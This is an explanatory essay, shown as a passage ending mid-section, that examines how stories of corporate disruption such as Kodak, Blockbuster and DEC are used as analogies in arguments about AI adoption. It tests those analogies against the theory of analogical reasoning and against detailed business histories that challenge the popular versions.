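# How reliable are stories of corporate disruption as analogies in arguments about AI?

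## How are corporate disruption stories used in arguments about AI?

A disruption story is a short account of an established firm that a new technology ruined, told as a lesson for others. The best-known ones concern Kodak and the digital camera, Blockbuster and online video, Nokia and the smartphone, and the carriage makers and the car. People now use these stories to argue about what companies, workers and governments should do about AI. They reason by analogy, using a past case with a known outcome (the source case) to draw a conclusion about a present case that is still uncertain (the target case).

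At a staff meeting in September 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the company to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker that had disappeared. Microsoft had cut thousands of jobs that year and was bringing staff back to the office three days a week. An employee in Britain asked about the mood of the company, describing it as "markedly different, colder, more rigid". According to Firstpost's *Satya Nadella says he's 'haunted' by AI threat* (2025), Nadella answered by talking about the company's survival. He said the industry was "full of case studies of companies that were great once, that just disappeared", and that DEC was a haunting example. Tangermann's *Microsoft CEO Concerned AI Will Destroy the Entire Company* adds from the same meeting that some of the people who contributed to Windows NT, the operating system Microsoft released in 1993, had come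 from a DEC laboratory that lost its staff to layoffs.

In the usual story, an established firm, or incumbent, loses to an entrant, which may be a start-up or a company from another industry. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, gave a version of it in a 2026 letter to investors. He wrote that size brings "complexity, bureaucracy and complacency" and that complacent firms miss rivals that "start small in one product but move rapidly to expand" (quoted in American Banker's *5 key points from Jamie Dimon's letter to investors*). Nadella granted in January 2026 that large organizations are still ahead in relationships, data and know-how, but said that those that fail to turn these assets into a new way of producing "really will be stuck" (Fortune, 2026).

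### Four kinds of argument

Some arguments use disruption stories to warn ordinary companies that they must adopt AI or die. *Half of the Fortune 500 are gone since 2000* (Hoffman, 2025) uses Blockbuster to make this case. Mike Hoffman, who runs SBI, a consultancy that advises companies on growth, remembers buying a Blu-ray player at Blockbuster and later using it as a first streaming device. The chain was selling devices that would help replace it while it put its money into late fees and store layouts. Hoffman argues that executives who ignore similar signals about AI are breaching their duty to shareholders, and that this time they will have no chance to recover. Hoffman also thinks it isn't enough to use AI to speed up an existing process, and compares this to a timber company tying chainsaws to its axes.

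"Adapt or die" was also the message of a March 2026 *Fortune* feature, *The AI era has a message for every CEO* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan draws the precedent from companies that succeeded with the web. Most companies in the 1990s treated it as a digital brochure rack, and business changed substantially only when a minority rebuilt their businesses around it. Nolan cites a Harris Poll in which 79% of US chief executives believed they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to show measurable gains from AI. Some of the people promoting the message also stand to gain from it. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, complains in the same article that too many executives are "listening to the people who built the tools".

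By July 2026 Nadella was also warning that adopting AI could destroy a firm. He told CNN that a firm that uses outside AI models without keeping control of its own data "will not remain a firm". Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*, points out that Microsoft hosts the cloud servers on which such firms could run their own models. So a speaker can warn of extinction from adopting AI as easily as from refusing it, and may have something to sell in either case, though that does not make either warning false.

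The advice to technology companies themselves is to spend heavily or be overtaken. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the plan in an April 2026 letter to shareholders. He said Amazon was not spending the money "on a hunch" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The plan followed his rule that when you find a "disproportionate" shift, "you want to invest as aggressively as you responsibly can" (letter quoted in IP Carrier, 2026). Jassy had stronger support for the plan than historical analogy, because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the planned spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. He expected much of that spending to earn money in 2027 and 2028.

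A disruption story adds a penalty for holding back to such a case. Tangermann sets the DEC remark beside Microsoft's plan to invest $80 billion in AI data centers, and ends by suggesting that the winners will score big while losers like DEC become a footnote. The link between DEC's ruin and the spending is Tangermann's. Nadella's words quoted in the article are about building what customers will come to expect "instead of being in love with whatever we've built in the past", and don't address how much to spend.

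Some executives tell workers that they must adapt to AI or become obsolete. IBTimes UK's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky Warns 2 Types of Workers 'Will Not Survive'* (2026) reports that Chesky warned in October 2026 that AI endangers managers who only manage people and employees who refuse to adapt. A month earlier, Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks, addressed creative workers' fear of AI in a letter. Knapp (2026), in *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*, quotes its central line, "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance". Nolan describes a 2025 memo in which Micha Kaufman, who heads the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told employees that AI was coming for their jobs and his own. Such arguments compare the individual worker to a disrupted firm, and treat reluctance to change as a character flaw in the worker, where the original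 stories described a company's attachment to its old business.

The broadest version of the analogy puts schools, governments or a whole society in Kodak's place. In February 2026, an essayist writing as DocIsInDaHouse applied the "innovator's dilemma" to society. The term comes from the business scholar Clayton Christensen's account of how successful companies perfect their present business and miss a disruptive change. As summarized in The Closing Window's *AI's Social Trap* (2026), the essay argues that governments regulate only after the damage, which worked while technology moved slowly. It argues that earlier revolutions gave societies generations to adjust, but AI will give them only months. On this view, schools, safety nets and the concept of work are "the Kodak and Blockbuster of social structures", and leaders should build protections before the data prove they are needed.

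Universities make the comparison on a smaller scale. HEDx's *Finding AI strategic sparkle to avoid our Kodak moment* presents a panel of Australian university leaders who see experimenting with AI as the way to avoid Kodak's fate. Simon Biggs, the vice-chancellor of James Cook University, argues much the same without mentioning Kodak. Future Campus' *AI already does "mass lecture + content + exam" better than universities* quotes a post in which Biggs wrote that AI already delivers lectures, content and exams "better, faster and cheaper". Unlike many who use the Kodak comparison, Biggs also explains how the damage would happen. Employers would design their own training with AI, stop paying a premium for generic degrees, and take the most profitable parts of professional education away from universities.

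### One argument written out

Hoffman's article is easy to set out as premises and a conclusion, because nearly all of the steps are explicit. (The Fortune 500 is *Fortune* magazine's annual list of the largest American companies by revenue.)

1. Blockbuster was a leading company, and the signs that streaming would replace video rental were in plain sight.
2. Its leaders went on refining the stores when they should have dealt with streaming, and for that reason the company was gone by 2010.
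3. Incumbents generally die this way. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies of 2000 no longer exist, and most of them failed because their leaders could not interpret the signals fast enough.
4. An established company today stands to AI as Blockbuster stood to streaming.
5. Therefore a company that does not put AI at the core of its business will fail too.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims, so they depend on whether the story is true. Blockbuster's former chief executive, James Keyes, denies that it is. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), he blamed "trial by the media" for the company's end and said that bad publicity "can create a run on the bank". Marc Randolph, a co-founder of Netflix, draws the standard moral that if a firm is unwilling to disrupt itself, someone else will always be willing to do it. Keyes has a reputation to protect, and Randolph is explaining his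 own company's success, so their accounts alone cannot settle what happened.

Premise 3 depends on whether the story is typical. A count of vanished companies is only partial evidence of that, because it doesn't show why they disappeared, and a company can leave the list because another bought it. The count also omits firms that were slow to adopt a new technology but survived.

Premise 4 needs a different test, of whether the AI case is like the old one in the respects that matter. An accurate and typical story about film rental shops might still be a poor guide for a hospital or a law firm deciding what to do about AI. An argument that fails any one of these three separate tests does not establish its conclusion.

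Aristotle described this kind of reasoning and called it the argument from example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives his example: the war against the Phocians was an evil to the Thebans, so war against neighbors is an evil, so it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight the Thebans, who are their neighbors. The last step is a deduction. All of the risk is in the step before it, which generalizes from one war to every war between neighbors, or from one video chain to every incumbent.

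### Why a shared cause counts for more than a likeness

Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy, because a resemblance can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, since those logical properties have nothing to do with gathering.

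In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out an analogy in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target, with matching features side by side. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the columns, and vertical relations connect the features within each column, for instance as cause and effect. Hesse required the vertical relations in the source to be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causes could operate in the target. She also ruled out an analogy if the two cases turn out to differ in a property or cause that is essential to it.

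Hesse's causal requirement is probably too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that metal points would also attract lightning. Franklin knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but his inference was still reasonable. However, he could call for a test of it ("Let the experiment be made"), while a chief executive deciding on an AI strategy has only one company and cannot run it twice.

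Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, has a more flexible standard, under which a good analogical argument states a clear relationship that can be generalized. The shared features must have a definite causal, statistical or mathematical connection to the outcome in the source case, and no critical difference can stop the same connection from holding in the target. The cases need not look alike. The psychologist Dedre Gentner makes this part of the definition in *Analogy* (2025), which defines an analogy as a likeness in the system of relations, whether or not the things related are similar. A video chain could then be a good analogue for a university, and a computer company could be a bad one for another computer company.

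Some similarities in an analogy count against its conclusion. Mars is frozen, like the Antarctic lakes where microbes live, but cold hinders life, so this similarity is a reason to doubt that Mars has life. Ancient Mars was probably warmer and is the better candidate, though it resembles Antarctica less. Similarly, an incumbent today may have a famous name and many customers, as Kodak did, but if Nadella is right that relationships, data and know-how help large firms, these similarities are reasons to expect the incumbent to survive.

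How well DEC's story applies to Microsoft depends on why DEC failed. The two look similar on the surface, since both are American computer companies that became powerful. Firstpost's account is that DEC could not embrace new technology such as RISC, a processor design based on simpler instructions. Tangermann refers to "significant strategic errors". Nadella's detail about the laboratory suggests a third explanation, that DEC let go of people who then helped a competitor. If DEC failed because it refused to embrace new technology, Microsoft hardly shares that fault, since it is putting $80 billion into AI. If DEC made the wrong bet, Microsoft's $80 billion might be a similar mistake. If the layoffs did the damage, the employee who complained about a colder company had a point.

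### Warning, prediction and proof

A speaker can use the same story to support conclusions of very different strength. Used as a warning, it supports only the claim that something could happen and deserves attention. Darwin used an analogy in this modest way when he argued that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing the idea against the facts. Nadella's remark about being haunted works as a warning, which requires only that a great company did fall in roughly the way described and that no decisive difference rules out a repetition. The remark doesn't establish how worried Microsoft should be.

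A prediction needs at least a rough probability, which a single failure can't provide. Estimating one requires knowing how many firms in a comparable position failed and how many did not. Randolph's "always" is a prediction about every firm that will not disrupt itself, and Hoffman makes a similarly broad prediction when he claims that only chief executives who build with AI at the core will thrive. Both predictions need evidence from far more cases than Blockbuster.

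Showing that a policy is right takes the most evidence. Even if a firm is likely to fail, someone recommending a policy must still show that the action was available to the firm in the story and would have saved it, and that it would work in the new case with benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Arguments from disruption stories often move from the warning to the policy in a sentence or two, linked by the word "adapt", which can mean buying software, dismissing managers or building data centers.

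Commentators used Kodak to support incompatible advice in August 2025. The National (2025) reported a professor's view that Kodak held a lesson for the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, because its advertising had taught people to use a new technology and made photography part of daily life. The same month, prompted by speculation that Kodak might close, Lynn warned in *The rise and fall of Kodak is a lesson* that Apple, Amazon and Meta are "only one misjudgement away from the same fate" and recommended diversifying early. But Lynn also thinks Kodak could have survived only by becoming a mobile phone maker, "an impossible task". If that is correct, better judgement would not have saved the company, and its fall is not evidence for diversifying early or any other strategy.

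## Did Kodak fail because it ignored digital photography?

In the popular version of the Kodak story, a Kodak engineer invented the digital camera in 1975, managers buried it to protect film sales, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. Mogg (September 2026) still wrote in *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* that the company kept the device "under wraps". The V&A, a London museum of art and design, has a page called *5 fun facts about digital cameras* with the heading "A mega secret and epic fail!"

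The dates in the usual Kodak story are right, but most of the explanation linking them is wrong. In *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, the management scholars Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) traced Kodak's decisions through its annual reports, executives' speeches, press coverage and stock analysts' notes. By their account, Kodak employed more than 145,000 people in the 1980s and spent four decades trying to find a second business as good as film.

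### The camera that Kodak did not sell

Kodak began working on electronic pictures before it built its famous prototype. In 1972 the company told 22 researchers to develop sensors that could capture an image electronically. They had a working device in 1979, and two years later Kodak built it into an industrial movie camera that took more than 2,000 pictures a second and cost $110,000.

Steve Sasson, a young electrical engineer in a different Kodak laboratory, built his camera separately. In the BBC's *A 'toaster with a lens'*, he recalls that nobody had asked for it and that he scavenged most of the parts, including a lens from a bin of used movie-camera components. The camera, finished in December 1975, weighed 8 pounds and captured 10,000 black-and-white pixels. It took 23 seconds to save a picture to a cassette tape, and he needed a television to display it.

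Managers asked Sasson why anyone would want to take pictures this way. He had compared the camera to a pocket calculator and a hobbyist's computer board, so one manager added up the prices of the two and said that a customer would pay $1,100 for far worse pictures than a $35 Instamatic took. Sasson had no answer. He guessed that a digital camera would need 15 to 20 years to match even the poorest film format. That was roughly right, since Kodak's first consumer digital camera under its own name came out in 1995.

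Vinokurova and Kapoor give much the same reasons for the decision not to sell. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, the resolution was low, and the camera would have been expensive. Fear for the film business also played a part. Sasson told WTOP (*Inventor of 1st digital camera*, 2023) that a camera without consumables "went against Kodak's business model". Snopes cites a *New York Times* report that Kodak's marketing department told Sasson it could sell one of his cameras but wouldn't, because doing so would reduce film sales. Snopes rates the claim that Kodak hid the invention a "Mixture" of true and false.

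The claim that Kodak "buried" the digital camera is the weakest part of the popular version. Kodak applied for a patent on Sasson's camera in 1977 and received it the next year, which put the invention on the public record. Part of the legend comes from Sasson himself, who told the *New York Times* in 2008 that management's reaction had been "That's cute—but don't tell anyone about it." Anthony (2025), in *Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*, calls that line inaccurate and the idea that Kodak missed the shift to digital the "lazy story".

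Sony is a useful comparison because it had no film sales to protect. It showed a prototype electronic still camera in Tokyo in August 1981 and expected to charge about $660. The camera did not reach American buyers until 1987, when it cost $4,000 and its pictures were still far less sharp than film. If fear of losing film sales had been the main obstacle, Sony should have been able to sell a good consumer camera much sooner.

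### From the megapixel sensor to the top of the US market

Sony's demonstration made Kodak's senior managers take a digital future seriously. In 1986 Kodak built the first megapixel sensor of its type, with about 1.4 million pixels, compared with 380,000 in the electronic camera Canon launched that year. Kodak's sensor could produce a small print about as sharp as one from film, but the camera that used it cost between $11,500 and $18,000 and had a 15-pound power supply. Most film cameras in use had cost less than $50 and took better pictures.

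In 1991 Kodak began selling professionals a digital camera that used a Nikon body. It cost $20,000 to $25,000, and Kodak had sold 974 by the end of 1994. Kodak's first digital camera for consumers, the QuickTake 100, came out in 1994. Kodak designed and manufactured it, and Apple marketed it under its own name. Consumers bought 80,000 in the first year, an eightfold jump in the number of digital cameras sold up to then.

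The mass market arrived later than Kodak expected. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, reports that Kodak lost $440 million on its digital projects in 1997, the year its chief executive, George Fisher, had expected them to start breaking even. World sales of digital cameras did not pass a million a year until 1999. That year, *Business Week* compared models from Kodak, Fujifilm and Sony and judged that Kodak's took the best pictures. Digital cameras outsold film cameras from 2002, and Kodak had the largest share of the US digital camera market in 2004 and 2005.

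Kodak does not seem to have ignored digital photography. According to the 2022 draft, Kodak forecast in 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is about when it did, and from the early 1980s the company put a third of its research budget into digital technology. Yet its digital photography business did not break even until 2003, 28 years after Sasson's prototype.

### Why the leading camera maker made so little money

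Kodak's founder, George Eastman, realized that the profit was in film. He wrote that "every camera is good for at least twenty spools of film", and Kodak cut the price of its cheapest camera from $25 in 1888 to $1 in 1900 so that more people would buy film. By the time of Sasson's prototype, Kodak had 90% of film sales and 85% of camera sales in the United States, according to a Harvard case study cited by Nearby Cafe.

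Film stayed profitable because it was difficult to make. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003, describes the process in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Machines coated a 60-inch-wide roll of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at precise thicknesses, while the roll moved at 300 feet per minute. Workers then cut and packaged the film, and the whole process took place in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could make film well enough, and on a large enough scale, to challenge Kodak seriously.

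Digital cameras needed none of that skill. The general semiconductor industry sold the parts to anyone who would pay, and Shih writes that a good engineer could assemble them into a camera. A company without its own factory could hire a contract manufacturer. When consumers finally wanted digital cameras, many firms were ready to sell them, and competition drove prices down. Shih notes that the same thing happened to Sony in televisions, where sets built from cheap standard components displaced its Trinitrons. Sony was an electronics company with no chemical factories to protect, so the loss of profit doesn't seem to have come from something peculiar to Kodak's culture.

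Meanwhile, film became more expensive to make as sales fell. Kodak's factories could make film cheaply only in huge batches, and the company couldn't stockpile several years' supply because film has a limited shelf life. Shih remembers a year's sales of one type of film falling below a single production batch. Discontinuing such a product pushed its users toward digital cameras and left fewer products to cover the factory's costs. Sales of cinema film covered much of the overhead until theaters switched to digital projection.

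Retailers also had less reason to stay loyal to Kodak. They had liked film because each roll brought a customer into the store three times, to buy it, to drop it off for developing, and to pick up the prints. As that trade declined, many were just as happy to use Fujifilm's paper and chemicals.

After Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, most people gradually stopped needing a separate camera. They also needed fewer prints, because they could show pictures on the phone's screen or send them to friends. Eastman's business had depended on a cheap camera that led people to buy film and paper, and smartphones removed what was left of it. Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's division, wrote in a comment on Shih's article that this second change did more damage than the first. He doubted that Kodak could have invented the iPhone and beaten Apple. This is close to Lynn's view that Kodak could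 not have become a phone maker.

### Copiers, drugs and ink

Digital cameras were one of several businesses that Kodak hoped would make up for slower growth in film. In 1975, the year of Sasson's prototype, Kodak launched the Ektaprint office copier. David Kearns, later the chief executive of Xerox, wrote that seeing the machine was like having an atomic bomb dropped on his company. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the market for high-volume copiers.

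Xerox responded by rebuilding its methods of design and manufacturing. It also had a much bigger sales and service force, and its copier revenue alone was about as large as Kodak's total revenue. Kodak's share of the high-volume market had fallen below 20% by 1984. The copier division lost $360 million in 1989, and Kodak sold its copier sales and service business in 1996. Kodak's better machine had not been enough, because the company couldn't match Xerox's other advantages, such as its sales and service force. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning whatever a firm needs besides the technology to profit from it.

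Kodak's move into pharmaceuticals built on a real strength, the library of 500,000 chemical compounds from its film research. To get drugs tested, approved and sold, Kodak bought Sterling Drug in 1988 for $5.1 billion, 62% more than Sterling's shares had been trading for. Kodak borrowed the money, which raised its debt from 35% to more than half of its capital. The business did reasonably well, and by 1991 the division that included Sterling brought in about a quarter of Kodak's revenue and earnings.

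The debt was a bigger problem. Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, later said that the chemical, photography and drug businesses were all "great businesses" but "they all had to be fed", and only film produced significant cash. In 1994 Kodak sold Sterling in pieces for a total of about $6.2 billion. That was more than it had paid, before counting inflation, interest and the money it had put into research. Kodak's mistake seems to have been buying a valuable business that it could not afford to keep.

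Kodak's last big plan was to sell printer ink, which had high margins like film's. It expected people to print many of their digital pictures at home. In 2005 it appointed Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, as chief executive, and in 2007 it launched printers that cost about $50 more than competitors' but used ink at half the price. The iPhone came out the same year. Kodak had to pay to expand the printer business while also paying to close film factories. It ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

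The popular version also gets the ending slightly wrong, because Kodak survived bankruptcy. It emerged in 2013 as a much smaller company, selling products such as commercial printing systems.

### What analysts said at the time

In 1992 Ty Govatos, who followed Kodak for the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, thought the company was spending too much on digital photography, though people who retell the story now tend to blame it for spending too little. He wrote of a "10-year panic in electronic photography" that was costing Kodak $200 million to $400 million a year in operating losses. Jack Blackstock of First Boston complained the same year that Kodak was taking cash from businesses it was good at to spend on ones it wasn't, and said that if it stopped, "they'd be in good shape."

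In 1985, when growth in film had slowed to about 4% a year, several analysts thought Kodak's move into life sciences was overdue. But when Kodak bought the drug company Sterling in 1988, many were appalled by the price. Alex Henderson of Prudential-Bache compared it to "buying a dog to pin the tail on". Others thought Sterling was a good fit. Peter Enderlin of Smith Barney said in 1989 that the acquisition might well be a resounding success but could take ten years, longer than investors would wait. Kodak sold Sterling after six years. Even Henderson had admitted in 1993 that the drug business had improved.

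The plan for ink also had support. In 2000 two analysts at Lehman Brothers called it "extremely important" for Kodak to own inkjet technology, because ink was one of the few products with margins like film's. So at one time or another, professionals had encouraged Kodak to diversify, to return to photography and to move into ink.

The analysts may have been wrong. The management scholar Mary Benner, whom Vinokurova and Kapoor cite, argues that analysts tend to be skeptical when established firms invest in disruptive technologies, and that kind of pressure may have made Kodak's position worse. But the analysts' notes are evidence against the idea that the correct strategy was obvious and only Kodak's managers missed it. Kodak's executives even tried to sell the company in the mid-1990s. According to the 2022 draft, they held merger talks with firms including Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and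 Procter & Gamble, but no deal followed.

### The case for inertia

In a more careful version of the popular story, Kodak saw the new technology clearly, but its beliefs about how to make money kept it from acting properly. Management scholars call this inertia. The best-known study of it, *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000), is about Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras. It uses the company's response to digital imaging to examine how managers' ways of thinking affect a firm's ability to adapt.

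Giovanni Gavetti retold Polaroid's case in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. By 1993 Polaroid's digital group had a working prototype of a megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first of its kind. Senior managers believed that profit in photography came from film and other consumables, which a digital camera didn't use. They won the argument, and the group had to work on a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001. Gavetti calls this "cognitive inertia", meaning that the firm's model of its business didn't change when its technical abilities did.

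Research spending alone can't disprove the charge that Kodak ignored digital photography, because Polaroid faces the same charge and also spent money on digital research. The important difference is that Kodak went on to sell its digital cameras, accept years of losses and reach the top of the US market.

Still, Kodak showed signs of inertia. Vinokurova and Kapoor concede that such factors "were likely present in some decision-making processes", as in many established firms, and argue only that they cannot explain the whole decline. The clearest example in their 2022 draft is copiers. Kodak was used to selling through dealers, and it hesitated to build the national sales and service force that leasing copiers required.

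Former insiders disagree about whether Kodak compromised its digital work to protect film. Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, replied to Shih's article that the company had squandered a dominant position before Shih arrived. In 1990 he was chief engineer of a digital system that made "fantasy" photographs at Disney's Epcot park and could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. He wanted to add an online service for sharing pictures, but says Kodak's strategy was to grow digital only where it did not threaten film. Shih calls the criticism "overblown". Neither is a neutral witness, because Shih was defending a division he had run and Waybright a project of his own.

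Waybright's complaint does fit Kodak's later handling of Ofoto, a photo-sharing site it bought in 2001, three years before Facebook began. Anthony writes that Kodak then made sharing harder and used the site to get people to print more pictures. Shih also grants that management did not fully recognize what digital imaging would do to printing. Kodak's commitment to prints looks like the same kind of thinking Gavetti found at Polaroid, and it lasted into the inkjet plan.

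If Kodak had pushed consumer digital cameras harder in the 1990s, it would probably have lost more money sooner, and phones would have taken the market anyway. Photo sharing is a better candidate for a missed opportunity. But Ofoto could have become Facebook only if Kodak had succeeded in a business that had little to do with film or cameras, and nobody can check whether it would have.

### How Fujifilm survived

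Fujifilm survived the same collapse in film sales. Shih attributes its survival to using the skills behind film, complex organic chemistry and high-speed coating, to make other products, and Vinokurova and Kapoor mention its moves into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. Fujifilm did not survive by winning the camera market, and the 2022 draft shows that it and Kodak spent similar shares of their sales on research. These facts count against the popular version, which implies that Fujifilm survived because it took digital cameras more seriously.

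Kodak had tried something very similar with Sterling, its drug business. It also owned Eastman Chemical, which it spun off around the time it sold Sterling, and which has since become a major producer of industrial chemicals, fibers and plastics. Fisher gave up both businesses to concentrate on photography and the opportunities of digital technology. So Kodak roughly followed the advice usually drawn from its story. It committed to the new technology in its own industry and gave up the businesses most like those that helped Fujifilm survive the decline of film.

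This doesn't mean Kodak should have kept them. It had heavy debts, and Shih points out that following Fujifilm's route would have meant giving up a great consumer franchise, which business schools don't teach managers to do. Fujifilm was also the smaller company, with a peak of 81,000 employees, and perhaps had less to replace. We can't tell from only two firms which of these differences mattered most.

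Kodak's history shows that a company can foresee a new technology, invest in it for decades and lead the market, and still fail because the new business earns far less than the old one did. The argument that Kodak ignored digital, so a firm that ignores AI will fail, therefore starts from a false premise. Kodak largely did what firms are now advised to do, which is to adopt the technology early. Shih suggests that managers ask whether a general-purpose technology is about to replace the one their firm depends on, and whether that will make it easy for others to enter the market. If so, he expects margins to fall however quickly the firm adapts, and the firm then needs to know what it can still do that its new competitors cannot buy.

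## What happened at Blockbuster, Nokia and Digital Equipment?

Blockbuster, Nokia and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) spent money on the technology they supposedly ignored, as Kodak did. They got into trouble in different ways, and people who were there still disagree about the reasons.

### The $50 million offer

In the usual Blockbuster story, the founders of Netflix offered to sell their company to Blockbuster for $50 million in 2000. Netflix was then a small business that mailed DVDs to subscribers. Blockbuster's chief executive, John Antioco, said no, and ten years later Blockbuster was bankrupt. Fortune (2026) calls his refusal a "famously shortsighted business decision". The Cato Institute, an American think tank, uses the story to predict that AI will destroy businesses and workers "unable or unwilling to innovate".

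The first-hand accounts agree on much less than this. Marc Randolph says the meeting took place in Dallas in September 2000 with Antioco present, according to *Blockbuster Could Have Bought Netflix for $50 Million*. His co-founder, Reed Hastings, has given two versions of the offer. In his book *No Rules Rules*, he says he offered the whole company for $50 million. In the version in Fortune's *5 things I learned from the New Yorker's feature on Netflix* (2014), he offered only 49% of it, and Netflix would have become Blockbuster.com. Raconteur reports an offer of 49% for $50 million, which would have valued Netflix at about $100 million.

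Antioco denied all this in a post that Frankel quotes in *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff*: "That didn't happen." (Frankel dates the meeting to 2002, but most accounts date it to 2000.) Antioco says he attended no meeting at which a sale came up. By his account, Netflix executives came to propose a licensing deal and made an off-the-cuff offer to sell when the talks stalled. His denial is therefore only partial, since he accepts that someone from Netflix offered to sell.

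So Netflix probably did make some kind of offer, but it isn't clear how much of the company was for sale or whether Antioco laughed. Randolph and Hastings are telling a story about being underestimated, supposedly by Antioco.

The refusal also looks more reasonable given the circumstances at the time. Netflix had about 300,000 subscribers, and Antioco cites Hastings's recollection that it lost $57 million in one year. Blockbuster's executives thought they could build an online business for less than it would cost to buy Netflix and cover its losses. Digital Tonto's *Why Change Doesn't Really Come From the Top* says they had signed a deal that summer with the energy company Enron to develop a streaming service. The deal failed, but Blockbuster was trying to stream films seven years before Netflix did.

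### Blockbuster's response to Netflix

In HuffPost's *The Fall of Blockbuster Video Stores*, Antioco recalls that outsiders expected technology to put video stores out of business even before he joined Blockbuster in 1997. The prediction eventually came true, but in 2004 Blockbuster still had 9,100 stores and $6 billion in revenue. A chief executive who closed stores in 1997 because of the prediction would have acted years too early.

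The DVD seriously damaged Blockbuster before streaming existed. Studios had charged $70 to $100 for a new film on videotape, so most people rented, but studios sold DVDs for about $20. Chicago Booth's *What Blockbuster Can Teach Us about Leadership in a Time of Change* describes a chain stuck with old tapes and, in many places, five-year leases on stores that suddenly had empty space. The Cato Institute adds that Warner Brothers had offered in 1997 to let Blockbuster rent out its DVDs before they went on sale, in exchange for 40% of the revenue. Blockbuster refused, and Walmart soon replaced it as the studio's biggest source of revenue. If one refusal ruined Blockbuster, this one is at least as likely a cause as its refusal of the Netflix offer.

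When the media group Viacom gave up control of Blockbuster in 2004, Blockbuster borrowed to pay its shareholders, chiefly Viacom, a special dividend of about $900 million. This left it with roughly $1 billion of debt just as it began spending heavily to compete with Netflix. Blockbuster's chief executive, John Antioco, launched an online rental service that year and abolished late fees at the start of 2005. GlobeSt's *Blockbuster Asserts Strategy* (2005) puts those fees at $250 million to $300 million a year.

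People still disagree about whether abolishing late fees was a mistake. Antioco said the company's data showed that stores without them did better than the rest, according to VideoNuze's *Former Blockbuster CEO and Investor Square Off Over Company's Failure*. Alan Payne, a Blockbuster franchisee in Texas, kept the fees because they got popular films back on the shelf. His stores were the most profitable in the chain, according to IMD's *What Netflix's Real Origin Story Teaches Us About Conquering the AI Storm* (2025).

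The teaching case *Netflix in 2011* reports that new releases made up 75% to 80% of demand and that customers wanted them mainly in the first three weeks. That fits Payne's reasoning, because a disc returned late missed most of the period when customers wanted to rent it. But Payne also stocked more unusual films and knew his customers by name, so the late fees may not explain his profits.

The investor Carl Icahn objected to the spending. In *Blockbuster's Former CEO on Sparring with an Activist Shareholder*, Antioco recalls that Icahn telephoned in early 2005 to say he had bought nearly 10 million shares. According to Antioco, Icahn wanted an extra $330 million in dividends, which Antioco told shareholders would be "tantamount to a liquidation strategy". Icahn won a shareholder vote that year and took board seats for himself and two allies.

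Antioco stayed, and late in 2006 he launched Total Access, which let customers return a DVD they had rented online to a store and take another home. Netflix had no stores, so it could not copy the program. Blockbuster's stores had become a complementary asset, though people who tell the story usually describe them as a burden. Antioco says that by early 2007 the program had led to serious merger talks between Blockbuster and Netflix.

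Then Antioco fell out with the board over his bonus. McIntyre (2007), in *CEO Leaves Blockbuster, Problems Stay*, reported his departure that March and noted that Apple, Amazon and others were already delivering films digitally. According to MESA, his successor, James Keyes, cut online spending and brought back late fees. Randolph has called this "one of the luckiest breaks in corporate history".

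Some retellings confuse Blockbuster's two chief executives, who had opposed strategies, and present them as one stubborn man. Fortune (2024) reports that Antioco said in 2008 that Netflix did nothing Blockbuster couldn't do itself, but Antioco had left the year before, and Keyes was chief executive in 2008.

### Would Total Access have saved Blockbuster?

Antioco thinks his online service would have reached 10 million subscribers by 2011 if his successor had kept it. He has an interest in believing this, although he also bought Netflix shares after he left and sold them long before they peaked. Icahn's opinion is better evidence because it goes against his interest. He wrote that Total Access "might have helped Blockbuster fend off Netflix", as Home Media Magazine reports, and that he still didn't know what would have happened without the dispute over the bonus.

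But MESA says that the online service and the end of late fees together "cut severely into Blockbuster's near-term cash flow". With $1 billion of debt, Blockbuster could not have kept up the program for long without more subscribers or patient lenders. Keyes blames the debt for the bankruptcy and leaves out his own change of strategy. In Fortune's *Blockbuster's ex-CEO, still plagued as 'the guy that failed to keep up'* (2024), he says that a third of the debt came due for refinancing in 2009, during the credit crisis.

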